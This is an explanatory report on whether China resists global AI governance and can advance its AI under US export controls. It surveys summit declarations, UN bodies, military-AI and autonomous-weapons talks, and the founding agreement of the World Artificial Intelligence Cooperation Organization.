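# China's position on global AI governance, and its capacity to develop AI under foreign restrictions

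## What is being claimed about China and AI?

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Both have companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Global AI governance means the rules, institutions and understandings between states, binding or not, about the development and use of AI. A recurring argument in American debates about it is that China will not accept global rules on AI and has what it needs to advance without them, so other countries can do little to change its course.

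In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department put export controls on the chips used to train the most capable models. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries or users. Earlier US measures had targeted single firms, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2022 rules a decisive shift. In July 2026 a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was founded in Shanghai on China's initiative. Two months later the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and how China would respond became a central question in Washington. On 3 December 2026 senators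 of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, about chips smuggled into China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the full hearing.

### The argument in steps

Few people set the argument out whole. Assembled from the forms in which politicians, executives and commentators use it, it runs like this:

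1. China resists global governance of AI.
2. China has the researchers to develop advanced AI.
3. Its institutions can organise the work, and it is rich enough to pay for it.
4. It has the technical capacity, in chips, energy and models.
5. Its government and companies face few limits on collecting data, from which AI models learn.
6. Therefore restrictions from outside would not change the course of China's AI.

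The claims about capacity are widely shared. Jin and colleagues attribute China's rise to much the same factors: government support for industry, strong technology companies, many scientists and plenty of data. They also cite the size of the home market. *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026), a news analysis, makes the usual institutional claim that one-party rule makes it much easier to commit money and resources on a massive scale. But Jin and colleagues do not draw the conclusion that others draw from these claims. They say US controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, and Chinese developers adapted.

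A person could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because a country may have plenty of researchers, money and data yet lack one thing it has to buy abroad. The argument therefore needs a further premise, which its proponents seldom state: that China can replace whatever foreigners withhold, and do so soon and cheaply enough that the loss makes little difference. The claim that China resists global governance is relevant to treaties but not to whether export controls work, since the United States can impose those controls without China's consent.

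### Who uses it, and for what

People most often use claims about China to argue against regulating or slowing AI in the United States. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, an explainer for *The Washington Post* (Phillips, 2026), gave the fear that China would get ahead as the main argument against regulation. In a typical case, on 13 September 2026, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted that some guardrails were needed but did not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

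This reasoning depends on China continuing at much the same speed if American companies slow down. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an opposing analysis, according to which China's progress depends closely on the pace of American progress, so stronger regulation of American companies would slow China as well.

Opponents of export controls cite China's capacities to argue that the controls could strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that restrictions could help Huawei, the Chinese maker of the Ascend AI chips, build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia has billions of dollars in sales at stake. Milton Mueller, who is outside the industry and directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen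 Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so building the rival it fears. If Huang and Mueller are right, restrictions change China's AI a good deal by hastening its independence from American chips, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that restrictions change nothing.

Supporters of export controls, most clearly Anthropic, share the worry about China's strength but reject the conclusion. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, the most important ingredient of frontier models, and attributes the democracies' lead in compute partly to US export controls. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in reply that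 Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic and Nvidia have opposing commercial interests, and neither is a neutral source on what chips do for China.

Others start from China's strength and argue for talks. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to AI risk, said on American television in September 2026 that the United States and China should find it easy to agree to slow down together. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, are less hopeful. They argue that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.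 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates this as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls.

Chinese commentators tend to see one policy behind all of this. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes experts who said that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the American columnist Thorbecke (2026) writes that AI executives often name China as the reason they cannot stop, though the fiercest pressure seems to come from their rivalry with one another.

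### What "resist" can mean

A government can resist global governance in four ways that people often run together, and evidence of one is weak evidence of another.

China can stay out of talks by declining to attend, join a body or sign a declaration. This is the easiest kind of resistance to observe, although a lapse in talks between two governments does not by itself show which of them caused it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Their presidents agreed in May 2026 to begin another.

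China can take part in global AI governance and still refuse binding rules. Most of what states have agreed on AI is voluntary, so a country may sign many agreements while committing to very little. This kind of refusal is not unique to China. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A year later, Trump told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

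A government can accept a rule but refuse verification, which lets other states check that it is keeping an agreement. For AI, verification might mean inspectors in data centres or records of where chips are and how they are used. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a long explainer on the forum LessWrong, josefely (2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one side alone does not work, then surveys methods of checking on both. Each government has a reason not to slow down if it suspects the other is secretly carrying on, and a promise that nobody can check does little to remove that suspicion.

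Finally, a country can refuse to limit its own AI development. It might attend every summit, sign a treaty against a particular use of AI and even admit inspectors to enforce it, without training its best models any more slowly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, calls "parallel" action, in which each country tests and restrains its AI for its own reasons and neither treats this as a concession to the other. China could then restrain its development without accepting any international rule. Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will not settle for second place is about its own development, and they do expect it to bargain.

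### What goes into a frontier model

The premises about capacity are claims about the inputs to AI development. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting text and other data, and later at carrying out tasks that people or programs score. Researchers and engineers design the model and run experiments to find which methods work. The data include text, code and images, along with exercises and human judgements created for training. Compute, or processing power, comes mostly from AI chips, which are processors built for training or running such models. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Developers need money for all of this, but they can buy only what suppliers are able and allowed to sell.

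The inputs to AI development can replace one another, within limits. Better methods, for example, reduce the compute needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. Jin and colleagues cite this as evidence that China can innovate under constraint. A developer can also save research effort by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Compute can also replace people, and this has become more important lately. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. If that continues, a country short of chips will also be short of research labour, no matter how many scientists it has.

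### Who makes AI policy in China

"China" in the argument stands for a number of bodies with different tasks.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Communist Party leadership | Sets the overall direction, through the Politburo and through Party commissions on cyberspace and on science and technology |
| State Council | Issues national plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy |
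| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online content, algorithms and AI services open to the public |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the electronics, telecoms and software industries and promotes the use of AI in manufacturing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans national research programmes and issues rules on research ethics |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in UN negotiations and presents its proposals on global governance |
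| National Data Administration | Has worked since 2023 on data infrastructure and on making data easier to share and trade |

China's Five-Year Plan coordinates the work of government bodies throughout the country. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the current plan covers 2026 to 2030 and is binding on those bodies. Local governments must draw up their own arrangements to carry it out, and local regulations that contradict national ones are invalid. The paper also describes the state as an investor, often with minority stakes in companies.

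China's commerce ministry answered Amodei's September essay by calling it further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI". Stan says the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. Because the ministry deals with trade, its reply is good evidence of how Chinese officials regard chip controls, but not of what Chinese diplomats would accept in a negotiation over safety.

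### Which restrictions, and what change

The outside restrictions in the argument's conclusion take several forms. Export controls are the best known. US controls cover advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and the government has been extending them to remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over the network. Limits on investment keep foreign money and the expertise that comes with it out of Chinese companies; US rules on this took effect in January 2025. Limits on access to models stop people in China from using foreign AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the US government's use of export-control directives as an effective "kill switch" for American models. Such a switch works on a model that its developer runs as a service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters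 anyone may download, run and modify.

A treaty limit differs from all of these because China would have to agree to it. Limits that other countries place on their own AI impose nothing on China, but they could still affect Chinese developers by leaving them less to learn from and copy, easing the pressure to race, or giving them time to catch up. Trump's argument against slowing down concerns only this last kind of restriction, so even conclusive evidence about chip controls would not settle it.

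"Course" is as vague a word as "resist". The course of China's AI has four parts: how fast its best models improve, how widely people and companies use AI, which technology it relies on, and which rules it accepts. A restriction may change only one of these, or it may change two in ways that the government imposing it would not both welcome. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that after the United States announced new rules on chips and overseas data centres in November 2026, the Chinese technology companies Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays, while China pushed harder for self-reliance. Delays would affect how fast the models improve, and self-reliance would affect which technology China's AI relies on.

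The effect of a foreign restriction has to be measured against what China would have done without it. Chinese models have kept improving under export controls, but the controls may still have slowed that improvement. The gap between Chinese and American models can also grow because American companies speed up, even if nothing changes in China.

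## Has China refused to take part in global AI governance?

China has taken part in most global AI governance efforts. Since 2023, it has attended the main international meetings on AI and endorsed most of the resulting texts on civilian AI, including some that the United States rejected. Its clearest refusals concern military AI, particularly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where other military powers have also refused.

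| Forum and text | Binding? | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | No | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | No | Proposed it | Joined the consensus |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI, September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | Has not signed | Signed |
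| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | No | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, created in August 2025 | No | Supported both | Voted against the panel's membership; sent officials to the Dialogue |
| REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague, February 2023 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, September 2024 | No | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
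| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, February 2026 | No | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Undecided | Reportedly open to a new protocol | Reluctant to accept binding rules |

This record shows that China has not refused to take part in international talks on AI governance. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept binding rules, because states have proposed almost none. The one treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation. China did not help negotiate it, so the fact that China has not signed is weak evidence of refusal. China did sign the intergovernmental agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as one of 29 countries to do so according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,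 2026).

### The civilian summits

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and that governments should work together to identify the risks. Six months later, China took part in the follow-up summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. In Paris, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed the summit's declaration.

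*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that China took much the same position at Bletchley, in Paris and at the United Nations: it wants strong international bodies that include everyone and decide by consensus. Seoul fits this description less well, because China did not sign the ministers' statement there. That statement was more specific than most summit texts and committed the ministers to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from AI. One missing signature would not show a pattern, but China made similar choices at the military summits.

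American policy has moved further. During President Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under President Biden, it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, led a General Assembly resolution on AI and backed the Council of Europe treaty. When the second Trump administration declined to sign in Paris, its officials had not yet rejected global governance outright, as CSIS notes, but they did so seven months later.

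### The UN resolution, panel and Dialogue

China's main success in the UN General Assembly is a resolution on AI "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping developing countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in a speech quoted in *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) that within two months China and the UN Secretariat had held a first training workshop in Shanghai for representatives of nearly 40 countries.

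The resolution concerns access to AI and places no limit on how any country develops it. China also attacks American export controls on the ground of access. China's UN mission said that the resolution supported an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard" and artificial barriers to technology, which CSIS reads as a clear reference to the US controls. China therefore takes part in UN governance partly to contest foreign restrictions. This motive does not make its participation insincere, but it is unrelated to limiting China's own AI.

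The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue grew out of a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which wanted governments to receive scientific assessments of AI similar to those they already receive on climate change. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on what AI can do and what risks it carries. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Neither body can make rules, and the Dialogue does not cover military AI.

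The United States nevertheless objected to both. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members, and its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2; only Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

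The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This is a demand about who may sell AI to whom, and it suits China as an exporter of AI products. Other governments also put access before safety. In the consultations before the session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, Tanner and colleagues report.

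The United States attended the first session, where Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

### What the United States rejects

The fullest statement of the American position is still Michael Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council in September 2025. Kratsios, speaking for the White House, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS found that no other country that spoke did the same. He also described concern about existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had criticized international efforts for tending towards "burdensome regulations" and being open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist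 Party. It proposes that other countries adopt American AI and American standards instead.

Trump took much the same position in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Bloomberg quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Of the two governments, the United States is therefore the one that speaks against global rules, although Xi's call for human control committed China to nothing in particular.

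A country can oppose a particular UN text on AI and still support AI governance. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States objected, as did the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law of any large economy. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. EconoTimes reports these details in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Similarly, if China refuses to sign one document, the reason may be its wording or its sponsor rather than a policy of refusing to take part in governance.

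### What Chinese diplomats talk about

Signatures don't show what China was trying to achieve. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Łódź in Poland, looked for evidence of its aims in 794 texts of speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They used the Chinese originals from the website of China's UN mission and marked passages on seven themes with text-analysis software: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security, and "hegemony and the West". They then counted how often a passage on AI also covered another theme.

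Only 322 of the 8,451 marked passages (3.8%) concerned AI. AI overlapped with another theme 412 times, including 165 overlaps with development (40%), 121 with governance (29%) and 54 with security (13%). Only seven overlaps linked AI to hegemony and the West, or eight counting mentions of the United States. Ma's attack on fences and barriers was therefore not typical. Chinese diplomats at the UN most often present AI as a way to help poor countries catch up.

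Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately vague. They argue that words such as "fairness" and "people-centred" attract wide support without committing China to any legal standard. They also find that Chinese diplomats leave out surveillance, data governance, and any means of enforcing rules. These conclusions are plausible, but the counts do not establish them. None of the seven themes covers surveillance or enforcement, so the claim about omissions rests on the researchers' reading of the speeches. They also did not code another country's speeches for comparison. Diplomats of most countries speak in generalities at the UN, so it is hard to know whether China's speeches are unusually vague, let alone deliberately so.

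The study's point about venue is easier to support. China's preference for the UN is real, but it also serves China's interests. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, so a government that speaks for them can expect to do well. CSIS likewise thinks that China sees the UN as a place to weaken American leadership in AI.

### Military AI: the REAIM summits

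The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits as a forum outside the UN. None of the three outcome documents is binding. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the endorsements. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the "Call to Action" in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither country endorsed the 2026 document in A Coruña.

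Only 35 of the 85 states present signed the 2026 document on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The report implies that China also stayed out in 2023, but it seems to treat the first two documents as one. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks after the summit, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45 names. The list does not include Russia, India or Israel. It does include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, so a large military does not rule out signing.

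In the document's 20 principles, states affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and promise clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agree to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". China could probably have signed without changing much, which makes its refusal harder to explain.

Chinese officials have not explained in any detail why China withheld its endorsement. After the Seoul summit in September 2024, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that the Chinese delegation had set out China's principles there and that China would stay open to working with others. Mao did not name anything in the blueprint that China objected to, and neither RSIS nor Dawn reports a reason from China for its decision in 2026.

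An objection to the venue cannot be the whole explanation, because China endorsed the Call to Action in the same forum in 2023. China's general statements do suggest such an objection, though. Wang Yi has said that the world has one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core, and Chinese diplomats regularly condemn "small circles" of countries that write rules for everyone else. A forum founded by two American allies might look like such a circle.

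A change in the documents fits the timing better. The first was a modest appeal, and the later ones went into more detail about what armed forces should do. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable in 2026 with endorsing more concrete policies. Afina was not speaking of China in particular, but China signed only the vaguest of the three REAIM texts, much as it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement.

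The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to tie their own hands while their adversaries remain free. By that explanation, China behaved as other strong military powers did. When the General Assembly passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, RSIS reports. China therefore withheld its support, as the other nuclear-armed states did, although it had agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use such weapons.

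### Autonomous weapons

The closest China has come to supporting a binding limit on a use of AI has been in the Geneva talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. In April 2018 it said that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. The talks have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

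How much the ban would cover depends on the definition. China's position paper that month listed five basic characteristics of the weapons in question:

- they are lethal;
- they work without any human intervention or control throughout their task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings, and can expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

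A 2022 Chinese paper defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by the same five traits. It classed weapons as acceptable if humans can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would endanger their own side. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets would fall outside the ban if an operator could call it back, or if its software did not change in service. Under this definition, China could support a treaty and keep nearly every autonomous weapon it is likely to build.

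When a General Assembly committee first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, in November 2023, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. American policy has since hardened. By the time the convention's parties met for their review conference on 16 November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The group named the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents, but not China.

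A majority of the parties at the conference backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but they didn't get one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters weakened the text to try to win over those two countries. The protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, and then just an instrument. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft only called for states to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, but Tariq Rauf, an independent arms-control expert, gives much the same account in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a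 Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

These accounts barely mention China. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), *The Guardian* listed China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That group also included European and NATO states, yet the same summary lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that resisted binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The phrase therefore leaves open whether China favoured a treaty or was only willing to go along with one.

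The consensus rule makes it easy to express such willingness. As long as Russia was certain to object, no other government had to show whether it would accept a binding text, or which weapons it would insist on leaving out. The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. If it produces little, the states that most want a treaty may negotiate one outside the convention, as others did when they banned cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. Deen quotes Rauf as saying that they are increasingly prepared to do so. No single state could veto such a treaty, and China would have to decide whether to join one that used a broader definition than its own.

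## What kind of global AI governance does China propose?

China proposes that each state set its own rules for AI, that governments coordinate through the United Nations, and that countries with advanced AI help others acquire it. Its main proposals are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026. In the speech, Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which puts some of these ideas into a treaty. The proposals mostly concern who can obtain AI and on what terms. They also cover testing and risk management in some detail, but nothing in them would oblige a company to stop training a model or withhold one.

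### From the 2023 Initiative to the Shanghai speech

Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's infrastructure projects abroad. A few days later, China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang, 2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, official English text) calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It calls on governments to test AI systems and regulate them according to risk, and on developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. These objections were clearly aimed at the United States,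 which had imposed controls on AI chips a year earlier. The initiative also supports talks within the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI".

Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Most of the plan's 13 points concern growth, including data centres, AI in industry and public services, open-source software, and training data. Only one is devoted to safety. In it, China asks for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, and ways to trace AI services in case of misuse. Elsewhere in the plan, China encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which might let one country accept tests done in another. That would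 be useful, but the plan sets no thresholds or deadlines and doesn't say who should do the work.

The plan also drops the 2023 call for an international institution to govern AI. China instead backed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the UN was about to create, neither of which can make rules.

In a speech a year later, Xi made firmer promises, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU. Because these promises include numbers, other countries can check whether China keeps them. The promises are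 also modest, since a thousand training places a year across more than a hundred developing countries is an average of fewer than ten each.

On the same day, China's economic planning agency and other departments published an action plan for AI cooperation abroad. Its eight areas include better data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

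### Sovereignty, access and open source

China uses "sovereignty" mainly to mean that each government decides which AI products may enter its market and what rules they must follow. Under the 2023 Initiative, a company that supplies AI abroad should obey the laws of the country it sells to. The Chinese version goes slightly further than the official English translation, which omits a clause about accepting the other country's legal jurisdiction (quoted in Yaqiu Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). The principle would apply to Chinese and American companies alike. A democracy could use it to demand that a Chinese chatbot discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and an autocracy to demand that an American chatbot avoid criticising its ruler.

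Wang objects that China's proposals protect states but neglect individuals. The Action Plan covers privacy and data security but leaves out freedom of expression and access to information. The Initiative does list democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but it attaches no rights to them.

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, and in the Initiative it also asks for decisions by consensus and a "gradual approach". Consensus protects small countries from having rules forced on them, but it also lets any large country block a rule it dislikes, as Russia did in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Binding limits on frontier models would therefore be hard to adopt by consensus, even if China did not object.

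China's proposals emphasize capacity-building most. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová interprets WAICO as treating safety and governance largely as giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. This is a reasonable priority for a government that fears its country will be left behind, but a country can pursue it fully without addressing the risks from the most capable models.

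China also calls for AI technology to be open source. This suits its companies, which already publish many open-weight models. Users have downloaded these models more than 10 billion times, by Xinhua's count. But the Action Plan asks for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants open-weight models to become the global default, especially in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). She thinks the main risk for China is commercial, because a company can't charge much for a model that anyone may download. The spread of such models would also make it harder to enforce a later agreement on what AI may do, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

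All of the proposals oppose technology barriers. The wording was mildest in 2025, when China asked countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". In 2026 Xi urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials describe American reasons for export controls. If other governments accepted this part of China's programme, China would get easier access to foreign chips.

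### The WAICO agreement

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the founding agreement by article. Its main provisions are these:

| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes: people-centred AI available to all; international cooperation without discrimination; a narrower gap between countries in access to AI; joint work on risks |
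| 3 | Restricts the organisation to civilian AI. Functions: matching suppliers with countries that need AI; capacity-building; coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards; joint research and open source; promoting global governance in line with the UN process; working with other organisations |
| 5 and 6 | A Council, which takes the decisions under an elected chairperson, and a Secretariat |
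| 7 | Two-thirds of members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of members present and voting |
| 9 | Money comes from members' annual contributions, outside donors and paid projects |
| 10 | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications |
| 15 | The agreement enters into force after three ratifications |
| 17 | A member may withdraw with at least a year's written notice |

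WAICO covers only civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and everything discussed at the REAIM summits. General-purpose models have both civilian and military uses, so members may disagree about what counts as civilian.

Each member's financial contribution to the organisation depends on its class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Members' wealth and ability to pay may also count. Companies, individuals, international organisations and non-member governments may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese or American AI company could therefore become a major donor to a body that coordinates rules for AI.

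None of the functions in Article 3 would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or data centre, license a model, cap the compute used in training, or punish a member. The closest is aligning and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, but a member that disliked them could leave after a year. China has therefore founded and joined a treaty organisation for AI without accepting any limit on its own models.

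### How many votes carry a decision?

Under Article 7, the Council votes only if its members have made every effort to reach consensus and failed. Consensus usually means that nobody objects. Magliveras gives two examples to show how few votes could then be enough, but both need correcting.

With 29 members, he writes, any 13 could carry a decision. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so at least 20 members must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, and 13 votes fall just short of that, so the decision needs 14. If more members attend, the number rises:

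| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume one vote per member and no abstentions. The effect of an abstention depends on what "present and voting" means. The agreement establishing the Global Green Growth Institute, an intergovernmental body, defines it as casting a vote for or against. If WAICO adopts the same definition, a member that abstains counts toward the quorum but not in the vote. When 20 members attend and one abstains, 13 of the 19 votes are enough. Magliveras's figure is correct in that case but not in general.

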